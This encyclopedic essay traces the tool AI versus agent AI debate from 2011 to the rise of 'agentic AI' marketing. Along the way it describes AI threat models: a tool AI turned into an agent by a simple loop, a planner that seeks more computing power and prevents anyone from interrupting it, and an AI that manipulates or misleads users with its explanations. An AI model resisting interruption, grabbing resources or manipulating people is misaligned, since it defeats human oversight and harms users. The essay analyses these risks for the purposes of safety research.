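# "Agent AI": From the Tool AI Debate to "Agentic AI"

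## What did "agent AI" mean in the debate of 2011 and 2012?

In AI safety, an agent AI is a system that calculates which action is best and then takes it. A tool AI makes the same calculation but shows the result to a human, who decides and acts. Both terms come from an argument in 2011 and 2012 over whether a very capable AI would have to act on its own, and how dangerous it would be if it did. Since 2024, companies have also used the terms "AI agents" and "agentic AI" more loosely to sell products.

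The debate started as a charity evaluation. Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which assesses charities for donors. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on the dangers of AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In May and June 2011, Karnofsky discussed the institute's work with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and one of the institute's major donors. On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky wrote on the forum LessWrong that GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, replied a month later.

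As Karnofsky understood the institute's position, someone might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, within 20 to 100 years. It would reshape the world to get the highest score from its utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. Nobody could stop it. The institute therefore wanted a theory of "Friendly" utility functions, ones reasonably in line with what humans want, before the first AGI arrived.

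Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, thought this plan was extraordinarily dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and qualified people had checked the argument that a certain utility function was Friendly, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He proposed instead an AGI that does not act at all.

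### Two programs with the same first step

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs with the same first step, which is to calculate from a body of data which action would maximize a chosen quantity. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for a person, giving the action, its probable intermediate effects, and other actions that also scored well.

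*Tools versus agents*, a LessWrong post published five days after the essay, uses the example of a request to prevent human suffering. The calculation might produce two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, whereas a person reading a tool's output could reject the plan to kill everyone.

Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings, ask again or ignore it. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to the program's behavior after the fact, as one can to any behavior, but he argued that no single quantity drives it, so it has no reason to trick anybody. He thought it was a category error to describe such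 a program as wanting something. Watson, the IBM system that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, could work as either a tool or an agent. On the show it ran in "agent mode" and spoke its answers, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score beside each.

Karnofsky made two claims based on these examples. First, he believed that programmers could isolate the calculation as a distinct step in most or all modern software, and so could replace the instruction to execute the result with an instruction to communicate it. He suspected, without much confidence, that the same was true of intelligence in general, since a mind has to consider and score its options before it acts on any of them. Second, he argued that because practically all software could run as a tool and usually did, the tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". He allowed for exceptions,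 such as a black-box copy of a human mind, but noted that nobody could write a Friendly utility function into one of those either.

People could also experiment with a tool AGI by giving it a candidate utility function, reading the plans it produced, and finding the flaws before any agent used that function. They could even ask it for help with the theory of Friendliness, which might make the institute's earlier work redundant.

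A tool sounds much like an oracle AI, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Many LessWrong readers saw no difference between the two, but Karnofsky thought they differed in motivation. The oracles he had read about were either unfriendly agents locked in a box or agents with the goal of answering questions helpfully, while a tool had no goals at all. Yudkowsky (2008) had already argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that nothing intelligent could lack goals, because an AI needs them to choose what to learn, how to filter what it senses and which of an enormous number of possible answers to give. Karnofsky found this argument vague and thought existing software was a counterexample.

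Commenters on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, tried to define the idea more precisely. One described a tool as a bare decision procedure that takes a set of options and their values from people, returns the number of the best option, and stops. Even an output such as "replace this program with a smarter one" would be a suggestion for humans to act on. Another commenter replied that any system able to solve general problems this way must have the goal of finding the best action, which makes it an oracle again. Some of this disagreement is about words. But a system that designs medicines might have to decide how to do research, which a route planner never does, so the success of route planners is weak evidence that general systems need no goals.

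### The "Google Maps AGI"

The idea is a year older than the essay. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a retrospective from 2023, treats the essay as the idea's first appearance. Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, correctly traces the idea to the discussion with Tallinn but dates the essay to May 2013, a year too late.

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published that discussion as a phone transcript followed by six weeks of email. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took part in the opening call on 10 May. Karnofsky asked why a computer that can calculate the consequences of possible actions could not simply report them. Tallinn worried that the calculation itself could be dangerous, because a powerful enough system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to find or check the answer. Amodei doubted the whole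 framework. He thought the leading possibility was that "friendly" and "unfriendly" would not apply to whatever actually happened.

On 18 May Karnofsky wrote his idea down as a short program. In plain words it runs like this:

```
scoring rule = built from what the user asked for
for each action on the list of possible actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    value   = scoring rule applied to outcome
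    if value is the highest so far, remember this action
report(the remembered action)
```

The top line turns the user's request into a utility function. Karnofsky assumed a program that understands requests about as well as a person does. The loop then goes through a fixed list of actions, and the predictor estimates the outcome of each one from a fixed data set larger than any human could process. Karnofsky imagined the predictor using the human method of prediction on better hardware. The next two lines score the predicted outcome and keep the best action found so far. The last line opens something like the Google Maps display, where the user can break the plan into parts and see the predicted results at different times and under different assumptions.

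Karnofsky thought only the predictor had to do anything that people and computers couldn't already do. He asked which line worried Tallinn, and Tallinn named the predictor. Nobody knew how to write that function, so both were guessing about what it would contain. By 22 June Tallinn was calling it "a rug" for sweeping all the potential problems under. They had agreed that the system was a full AGI, so everything dangerous about an AGI could be inside that one function. Karnofsky saw it as a formula that takes in data and gives out a forecast. He pointed out that people estimate the results of an action without performing it, and that a computer could do the same.

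Tallinn's other objection was that even if the system only answers questions, someone can write a trivial "master" program that queries it for the best next action, carries that action out, and repeats. His example was a loop that keeps querying the system for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The combination is an agent, although the question-answering system itself has not changed.

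Karnofsky answered on 15 May that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects the two and puts Google Maps in control, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Ten days later Tallinn asked whether adding such a loop would be "rather trivial". Karnofsky replied the next day, "Probably though not definitely," which gave up his claim that it would not be easy. His reservation was that a program sending packets might accomplish less than a well-funded human with a body. His remaining claim, that reasonable people would not be tempted, is about how people behave. If one short loop turns a tool into an agent, the tool's safety depends on everyone who has a copy choosing not to write that loop.

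Karnofsky told Tallinn that even the tool by itself would be an enormously dangerous thing to own, because it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about anyone attaching a destructive loop to it.

### Self-improvement, data and the race for power

In May 2012 Karnofsky answered in advance three replies he had often heard. One was that AGI would come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that this process must produce an agent. Many people believed this, but Karnofsky disputed both claims. He argued that self-improving algorithms had not led to many "explosions" so far, and that any program able to improve itself in the relevant way would probably already be useful enough for its owners to skip the self-improvement. He also argued that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement,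 or stop at a set level of intelligence, and become a better tool.

Karnofsky had explained that last point to Tallinn. He argued that a chess program can learn by trial and error because its programmers can simulate chess perfectly, but nobody can simulate the whole world. To tell a program which changes to its code count as improvements in general intelligence, its makers would first have to understand general intelligence, and at that point they could build the AGI directly. Tallinn replied that a nonhuman mind would find easy improvements that people had missed, and that software teams are always short of programmers and would put an early AGI to work on its own code. Karnofsky agreed that they would ask it for ideas but doubted that they would let it act on its own.

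The second reply was that a system must gather data to score its options well, and gathering data is itself a way of acting. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as given, apart perhaps from a few safe, predetermined actions such as querying a Google service. If more data would help, the tool would report this and explain how to get it. Over time, its makers could stop having humans review such requests, one domain at a time, where review had proved unnecessary. This answers the objection as people put it to him, but it also describes how a tool might gradually become an agent, with a good reason for each step.

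Others expected people to build agents on purpose, to outrun rival teams. Karnofsky mostly sidestepped this objection. He argued that a programmer greedy enough to release an untested agent would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and would hardly slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. The remedy, he argued, was security measures that stop people from launching such systems. This argument has force as a criticism of the institute, but it does little to defend the forecast that AGI would arrive as a tool, since it leaves open how many people would be in that kind of hurry. Tallinn had also asked whether competing groups would want to cut the time their systems spend waiting for a human. Karnofsky had said yes, but thought it hardly relevant, because whoever switched on the first such system would probably have won already.

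### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) counted four "magical" components in the little program, using a term of art for parts whose workings nobody has explained. They were the part that understands what the user wants, the model of the world that predicts consequences, the planner, and the part that explains the plan to the user.

The planner is on his list because no real program can try every possible action. Even Google Maps does not check every route. The planner would use search methods that skip most of the possibilities and may miss the best one, so its answer would depend on those methods as well as on the scoring rule. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube as an example. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves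 every position in 20 or fewer. A human brain running faster would not have found those solutions, because people found them by inventing new algorithms and running them on computers. A planner that beats humanity at such problems must therefore be able to do original research and write its own code, not just run a fixed human method on better hardware.

His objection to the `report` line was more damaging. When a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. When an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, humans cannot even verify that the molecule will fold as predicted. The user has to trust the plan without being able to check it, which removes much of the value of having a human decide. If the program must produce plans that people can understand, it has to choose its explanations by their effect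 on a person, and somebody has to specify which effect it should aim for.

Yudkowsky used an example from a LessWrong commenter to show how this goes wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that death is near and unavoidable, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the prediction was accurate. Yudkowsky added that if the designers instead reward good outcomes, the AI may tell the user something false because believing it leads to a result the AI scores as good. If they reward the user's happiness, the AI has a reason to talk the user into taking drugs.

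Karnofsky's definition contains an answer to this, which is that the tool should not choose its explanations by their effects. He made that explicit in the comments below the reply, using as a test case AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. He suggested calculating the policy that AIXI would follow and printing it with a fixed routine that no utility function drives, without writing any code to carry it out. People would question the output and adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then put it into practice by other means.

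Yudkowsky answered that a fixed routine would have nothing readable to print. AIXI predicts its sensory input with a huge collection of arbitrary programs, and nobody knows what their internal states refer to. Its plans are strings of raw motor commands. Someone who asks what a plan will do to X wants to hear about the effects people care about, since a list of every effect would never end. If a plan frees up storage space by overwriting everyone's music, the program will mention this only if it has the information that people value music. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not "think" like a person either, yet its developers made it produce a map that people can read. Yudkowsky thought that comparison was far too easy. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest in film recommendation, was a blend of 107 algorithms, and it would be much harder to find out why it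 recommended anything. Karnofsky suspected that its engineers had good interfaces for doing so, and said he might look into it.

The two men disagree here over a trade-off. Nothing rewards a fixed display for misleading its reader, but it may be useless for plans that no human could follow. A display that adapts to its reader is more useful, but adapting it is also a way of acting on that person. Yudkowsky did not show that the gap is impossible to close. He wrote that a superhuman planner with readable thoughts was hard but "not unthinkable".

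Karnofsky's claim about ordinary software was weaker. Yudkowsky pointed out that most code runs without human approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without a prompt, factory robots move parts instead of advising workers to move them, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the small part of software that interacts with them, but in the rest, human advice usually costs too much or adds too little. A trading program *could* print its recommendations and wait, so these examples don't refute the first half of Karnofsky's claim, that software can run that way. They do undercut the second half, that it usually does, and the forecast about AGI depended on that half.

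Yudkowsky wrote that tool AI was one proposal among many and had not been the obvious answer for AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, so the institute had not been negligent in passing over it. He thought that building a tool AI safely would take mostly the same skills as building a Friendly agent, but he did not reject the idea outright or argue that nobody could build one. Karnofsky called tools dangerous, though "much safer than agents", and more likely to come first. He never said that agents were impossible. He later changed his mind about the risks of AI.

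The two sides disagreed mostly about likelihoods. In June 2011, Tallinn put the probability at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be a Google Maps AGI, have no side effects, and never serve to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky thought that most of their differences came from intuitions about philosophy and about how people would use such a system, more than from computer science. They might have disagreed less if they could have answered a technical question: how much safer is it to have a human approve each suggestion? Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought about this question a lot but had not made much progress on stating it precisely.

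## Why did Gwern argue that tool AIs would become agent AIs?

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued mostly about whether a tool AI would work and how safe it would be. The independent writer Gwern Branwen asked whether people would keep using one. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which Gwern published in 2016 and has extended since, gives two reasons to expect agents to replace tools. The first is economic, since people pay for results and a human who approves every step slows things down. The second is that agents would be more intelligent. Gwern thought they would beat tools even at prediction, because a system that can choose what to compute and what to learn from will learn more.

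### The human as the slowest part

Gwern first argued that buyers want results more than advice. Traders want the profit from holding a stock for a few microseconds, however good the advice on which stock to hold. People use directions from Google Maps because they still have to drive themselves. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next. It then switched to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it toward those that earn more reward. The work's lead author called the switch YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state." A tool in Karnofsky's sense is supposed to have no incentive to steer its users.

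Human approval also takes time. Gwern applied Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the improving part takes, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes. In Gwern's example, a human overseer causes half the delay in a high-frequency trading program's decisions, so the program's share, p, is also 0.5. If the program becomes 10 times faster, the whole process becomes 1.8 times faster. If it becomes 100 times faster, the whole process becomes 1.98 times faster, and no improvement to the program alone can make the process more than twice as fast.

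By the same arithmetic, the temptation to remove the human grows as the program gets faster. At the start, removing the overseer would double the speed. Once the program is 10 times faster, the overseer causes 91% of the remaining delay, and removing that person makes the process 11 times faster. At 100 times faster, the gain is 101-fold. For gains that large, a firm might accept a replacement that was worse than the human in many other ways. Gwern thought this helped explain the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital, where people could not find the fault and step in before the losses mounted.

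How widely this argument applies depends on p. Trading is close to the worst case for human approval, but if a chemist spends a day reviewing a drug design that then needs years of trials, skipping the review saves almost no time.

Humans also make mistakes, and Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters were winning games by leaving most of the play to the program and picking among its suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made an error, sometimes just a misclick. The human's role has since shrunk mostly to preparing openings.

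The rules of chess fix the goal, so the human partner could help only by finding better moves. Karnofsky's human was supposed to reject plans that scored well but that nobody wanted, and someone who is useless at finding moves might still be good at that. Gwern answered that people lose this ability too, once they can no longer follow the AI's choices and have stopped practicing making their own. Drivers follow GPS directions without thinking, and Gwern saw signs that operational pressure was leading the human overseers of American military drones to approve decisions automatically. Gwern granted that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the move to agents, but argued that the pressure to make that move would always exist.

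### Choosing what to learn

Tallinn and others had already raised the economic argument. Gwern's argument about intelligence was less familiar, and a small search problem illustrates it. A program has to find a hidden number between 0 and 1, and after each guess it is told whether the number is higher or lower. If it makes 100 guesses at random, the closest guesses on either side of the number are about 0.02 apart on average. If it instead places each guess inside the remaining interval, 100 guesses shrink that interval to about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, the limit of the computer's precision. Halving the interval each time would reach that limit in 54 guesses.

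Both versions of the program get the same kind of feedback and differ only in how they choose guesses. Gwern cited theoretical results with the same pattern. On some simple problems, reducing the error to ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples if the learner gets them at random, but only on the order of log(1/ε) if it picks them itself. Ignoring constants, an error of one in a thousand takes about 1,000 random examples or about 10 chosen ones.

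Gwern found choices like this at five levels of a neural network's work and called them all actions. The last column below adds what each example changes outside the computer.

| Level of action | Example | Effect outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Within a computation | A translation network looks back at the most relevant parts of a sentence | None |
| During training | A program picks the next batch of examples to train on | None |
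| Selecting data | A program queries a search engine for the videos that will teach a classifier most | Search queries |
| Designing the network | An RL program chooses the network's architecture | None |
| In an environment | AlphaGo, a Go program, improves by playing against itself | None, though a robot arm learning to grip would move real objects |

AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which brought it to a professional level. Playing against itself then made it better than any human player, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in those games.

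Gwern argues that choosing data helps so much because most data teaches a system little. A system that already predicts common cases well gains almost nothing from more of them. In many tasks, success is also too rare to turn up by chance. A data set of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that can only study the data has nothing to imitate. If the system controls the arm, it can try its best guess, learn from the result and try a better one. Data from experts lacks examples of the stupidest mistakes, because experts avoid them. Go programs that learned only from human games could have serious trouble answering strategies so bad that no human in the data had used them.

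Gwern acknowledged that agent AIs are harder to build, can need far more computation to train, and sometimes need more data. He called RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though the least bad way to learn to control something complex. His claim was about how good agent AIs would eventually become, and he thought their advantage over tool AIs would probably grow as computers and data sets grew.

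### Can an agent always do what a tool does?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also gives what Gwern called a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool, so tools are a subset of agents. The best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any subset. An agent can therefore match a tool where acting does not help and do better where acting helps.

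This is true, but it only compares the *best* agent with the *best* tool. Training produces one particular system, and searching a larger set can easily produce a worse one if data or computing time runs out. Gwern partly addressed this by requiring that the agent have enough data to learn when to stop acting and a time horizon long enough for exploration to be worthwhile. The proof does not show whether a real project meets those conditions. It also allows a tie, and Gwern accepted that someone could agree with it and still think agents and tools equally intelligent.

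It also leaves out safety. An agent that *chooses* to do nothing may give the same answers as a system that cannot act, but its owner has to trust it to keep making that choice. The agent can be the worse option if the comparison includes the risk of a harmful action, or the work of ruling one out.

A bigger problem is that Gwern and Karnofsky have different kinds of action in mind. Karnofsky worried about a system that executes its plan in the world, while most of Gwern's examples are choices a program makes about its own computation. A route planner still only displays a route, even if it decides which roads to examine first and an RL program designed its architecture. So the argument about intelligence gives good reason to expect that strong tools will contain many parts that make decisions, but it doesn't follow that anyone will let those tools act without approval.

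Gwern rejected a sharp line between tools and agents, arguing that there are only layers between the core of an algorithm and the far edge of its environment, with more to gain from each layer the algorithm can control. Gwern's example was Google Maps, whose directions so many drivers follow that they change the traffic and can make it worse for everybody. Gwern assumed that Google constantly tests variations on users to increase usage, and so called the product a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. This is a fair objection to Karnofsky's favorite example, because nobody gets to approve the combined effect on a city, even though each driver can refuse a route. Still, it is the company that pursues usage here, through a product with millions of users, and the software itself can only choose what to show on a screen.

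Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Gwern quoted at length, describes a more direct way for actions internal to a computation to lead to actions on the world. Software that plans its own search for a solution might plan to get more computing power and to prevent anyone from interrupting it, because both would help the search. If it could carry out that plan, it would be acting on the world. Gwern had thought this mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, turned out to imitate agents well.

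This leaves open how much intelligence depends on acting outside the computer. AlphaGo didn't need to do so, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. But Karnofsky had told Tallinn that nobody can simulate the whole world. Where simulation is inadequate, as in much of biology, a system that learns by experiment needs real experiments. People can still approve each one, but this would again slow the process down, so in these fields the argument about intelligence depends on the economic argument.

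### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky was moving away from his forecast for mostly different reasons. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once wondered why so few experts worried about advanced AI. He had guessed that they had strong reasons they weren't bothering to explain. The distinction between tools and agents seemed to him a good candidate, particularly since friends in technical fields often found the tool idea intuitive.

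That post summarized a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks but had no concrete arguments against them. *Superintelligence* was then received much better than he had expected. The AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher answer the book with anything like his own distinction between tool and agent AI. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the counterarguments he had not heard did not exist.

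This was the most important factor for Karnofsky, but it is a reason to stop deferring to silent experts and is little evidence about whether tools can work. A secondary reason, more relevant to that question, was that he had come to think RL might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning and RL also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answer, which his tool was supposed to show. He had known in 2012 that both were possible but had thought them unlikely.

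Karnofsky's claim differs from Gwern's, since an agent could be easier to build without being more intelligent. He saw "a greater risk that this approach will prove infeasible" but did not rule it out, and he added that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

### Services and legal limits

Some later defenders of non-agent designs accepted much of Gwern's evidence. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) also pointed to RL programs that design neural networks, and cited some of the same experiments. Gwern had taken them as a sign that everything gets better with more agency, but Drexler thought they showed that many specialized systems could automate AI research one task at a time. He thought people could eventually order any service they needed, including the development of new services, without anyone having to build a general agent.

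Drexler's main example was translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends once it has turned one text into another. Training it harder for quality and efficiency would focus its computation on that task and would not encourage planning beyond it. Drexler also addressed the bottleneck, arguing that basic AI research could run fast with little human guidance while people guided the products that act on the world. Developers need that guidance anyway to find out what their customers want.

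Drexler's services include "stable, task-oriented AI agents", many of which could work without a human approving each step. He denied that a general agent that keeps rewriting itself would offer anything the services could not. If he is right, buyers have little reason to want one. But he warned that the same services could make such an agent easier to build, so weak demand would not stop someone who still wanted one.

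The physicist Anthony Aguirre wanted the law to provide that protection. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) agreed that competition was driving companies toward autonomous systems, and saw the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He used "Tool AI" for controllable systems that lack high levels of at least one of the three. This is broader than Karnofsky's meaning because it can include a self-driving car, which acts by itself but does only one thing.

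Under Aguirre's plan, developers of a system with all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for the harm it does even if nobody could prove negligence. Weak, narrow or passive systems could be exempt. A company would then have to weigh the savings from removing the human against the damages it might owe. Aguirre also proposed hard limits on computation, starting at 10²⁷ operations in total for any model's output and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. He thought governments could enforce these limits because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips, and the chips can have built-in locks.

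He acknowledged that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous, which was Tallinn's objection in 2011. Better algorithms also make a fixed limit on computation less effective. Aguirre cited a finding that image recognition needed 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance. At that rate, 10²⁷ operations three years from now would achieve what takes about 1.6 × 10²⁸ today, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

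### The "Scientist AI"

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has returned to the technical question of whether a highly intelligent system can do without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world, help human researchers, and act as a guardrail on agents that other people build. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ability to affect the world. It wants to increase intelligence and limit the other two. This division avoids the ambiguity in Gwern's use of "action".

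*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) works out the core of the design. Before training, a program rewrites ordinary text as records of who claimed what. The predictor then has to explain why someone wrote a sentence, and gets no reward for imitating the writer. It estimates the probability of statements given a fixed dataset. Training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers, and developers may not use those outcomes to choose between saved versions. This rules out RL that rewards preferred real-world outcomes, as YouTube's did. The design still allows some of what Gwern called action, because a second component, the "Explainer", learns which hypotheses are worth considering for each question.

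The safety argument ends in a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Before training starts, some share of the predictors at each level of training error is dangerous, and R is the largest such share. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. Both claims are assumptions about real training runs. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as a formal case with proposed experiments, rather than an absolute guarantee.

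*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a separate objection to the guardrail, arguing that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. Bengio's group had acknowledged that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. The critics ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system, since the Scientist AI would be about as capable and probably cost about as much to run. One answer, suggested by Gwern's economic argument, is that people will want whichever system gets the job done.

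As of 2026, the Scientist AI is still under development. Bengio and colleagues specify what the program that rewrites the training text must achieve, but they do not provide a finished algorithm for it. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and test the main components at scale.

The design also lets the system act when it has to, through separate code called a scaffold. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. This resembles the "master" program in Tallinn's objection, which turned a question-answering system into an agent by querying it about what to do next. But developers can inspect the scaffold, and the predictor checks proposed actions for harm. The 2026 bound covers the predictor and its guardrail but not larger agents that people build around them, which LawZero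 says it is currently researching.

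## How did "agentic AI" become a commercial label, and what does it mean?

Software companies were already advertising "agentic" AI when Bengio proposed a "non-agentic" AI in 2025. Both words come from "agent", a much older term that computer scientists had never agreed how to define. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions. One, from a leading AI textbook, covered anything that senses its environment and acts on it. They objected that if taking input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent.

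Their own definition required a system to act over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in ways that affect what it senses later. A thermostat meets this definition, but a payroll program doesn't, because it runs once and its output normally has no effect on its next input. They also wrote that an agent doesn't need anyone else to interpret and use its output. Karnofsky made nearly the same distinction in 2012, when he described a tool as leaving that work to a human.

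Franklin and Graesser noted that in everyday English, an agent is either someone who acts or someone who acts for another person with permission. IBM combined the two meanings when it defined agents at the time as software that carries out operations for a user with some independence, a definition that would fit in an advertisement today.

Psychologists had also used "agentic" in two nearly opposite senses. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Stanley Milgram described experiments in which people gave a stranger what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. He used "agentic state" for the condition of people who see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes. Albert Bandura later used "agentic" for people's capacity to direct their own lives. Buyers of agentic software want some of each, since it should follow their wishes but work out the steps by itself.

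### A matter of degree

The current use of "agentic" in AI owes much to Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They declined to sort systems into agents and non-agents, and listed four characteristics that make a system more agentic:

- **Underspecification:** it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a human in the loop, meaning a person who can step in or must approve them first.
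- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if it had a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another, or it predicts far ahead.

Their example was a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, pick the papers and write up the results. A more agentic system would take only the topic and do the rest. They distinguished agency from autonomy, because a factory robot can run for a long time without an operator but does only one fixed job.

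OpenAI took up the word in December 2023 in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. In it, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues defined "agenticness" as how well a system can pursue complex goals in complex environments, adapting to surprises and needing little supervision. For example, an agentic assistant asked to help bake a chocolate cake would find the ingredients, order them and have them delivered with a recipe. They saw no clear line between agents and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. In a 2024 talk on the OpenAI Forum, a speaker called "agenticness" "kind of a mouthful" and said that many lawyers preferred "agency".

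OpenAI's definition was less strict about what counts as a goal. Chan and colleagues had referred to a measurable objective, which is still close to a utility function. In OpenAI's paper, Shavit and colleagues assumed that one can describe an agentic system as having goals, but they counted following a user's instructions as a goal.

Andrew Ng (2024), an AI researcher and teacher, made the case for the adjective "agentic" to a wider audience in *Welcoming Diverse Approaches Keeps Machine Learning Strong*. He was tired of arguments over which systems were true agents. Many systems fell between a model prompted once, which clearly wasn't an agent, and a program that plans, uses software and works through many steps, which clearly was. He thought that calling systems agentic to different degrees would let more people join in. He compared this with machine learning, which had welcomed methods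 as old as linear regression, while some statistics departments had told newcomers that their work wasn't really statistics.

Treating "agentic" as a matter of degree works well for researchers, who lose little by including a borderline case. It is less helpful to customers, who need to know whether a product will do the job alone, because sellers can use the word for almost anything if every system is agentic to some degree.

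Meanwhile, another group was using "Agent AI" to mean something else. Zane Durante and colleagues published a survey with that title in January 2024. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Position Paper* (Huang, Wake and colleagues, 2024), defined it as a system that acts autonomously on what it senses, in a physical or virtual environment. The researchers were mostly interested in robots, games and healthcare, and wanted to reunite fields such as vision and planning that AI researchers had split apart. They also counted speaking to a person as an action, so many systems that Karnofsky called tools would be agents under their definition.

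### Did the word come from the tool AI debate?

No document in this history shows that the term "agentic AI" came from the tool AI debate. Chan and colleagues explained their idea of agency using AI textbooks, reinforcement learning, philosophy, and economic theory about people who delegate tasks to others. They argued, as Gwern had, that firms would profit from systems that need less human work, but they cited neither Gwern nor Karnofsky. Shavit and colleagues credited their usage to Chan's group. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) came closer to the 2012 distinction by contrasting agents with systems that "only aid human decision-making" or produce outputs without acting in the world, but it cited Chan's group, OpenAI and a 1997 paper by Lieberman for the term.

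The two groups had some ties, however. Chan had funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell. Chan and colleagues also cited a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro on the drives that advanced AI would have, which Karnofsky had criticized in 2012 for assuming that AGI would be an agent. Some indirect influence is therefore possible, but the simpler explanation is that both groups found the idea in older computer science, where it was common.

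The evidence is better for borrowing in the other direction. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a 2024 forum post about large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-4, contrasts "tool LLMs" with "agentic AI", using one word from each tradition. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns that the labs are trying to make their AIs "agentic".

### From research to marketing

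Ng wrote in 2024 that he was more likely to read an article if it contained the word "agentic", because mainly technical people used the word and he expected less "marketing fluff". He added "for now!", and the word soon became a commercial label. In September, Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, launched Agentforce. In October, the consulting firm Gartner put agentic AI at the top of its list of technology trends for 2025. By the following summer, companies such as Salesforce and Oracle were putting billions of dollars into agents, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025).

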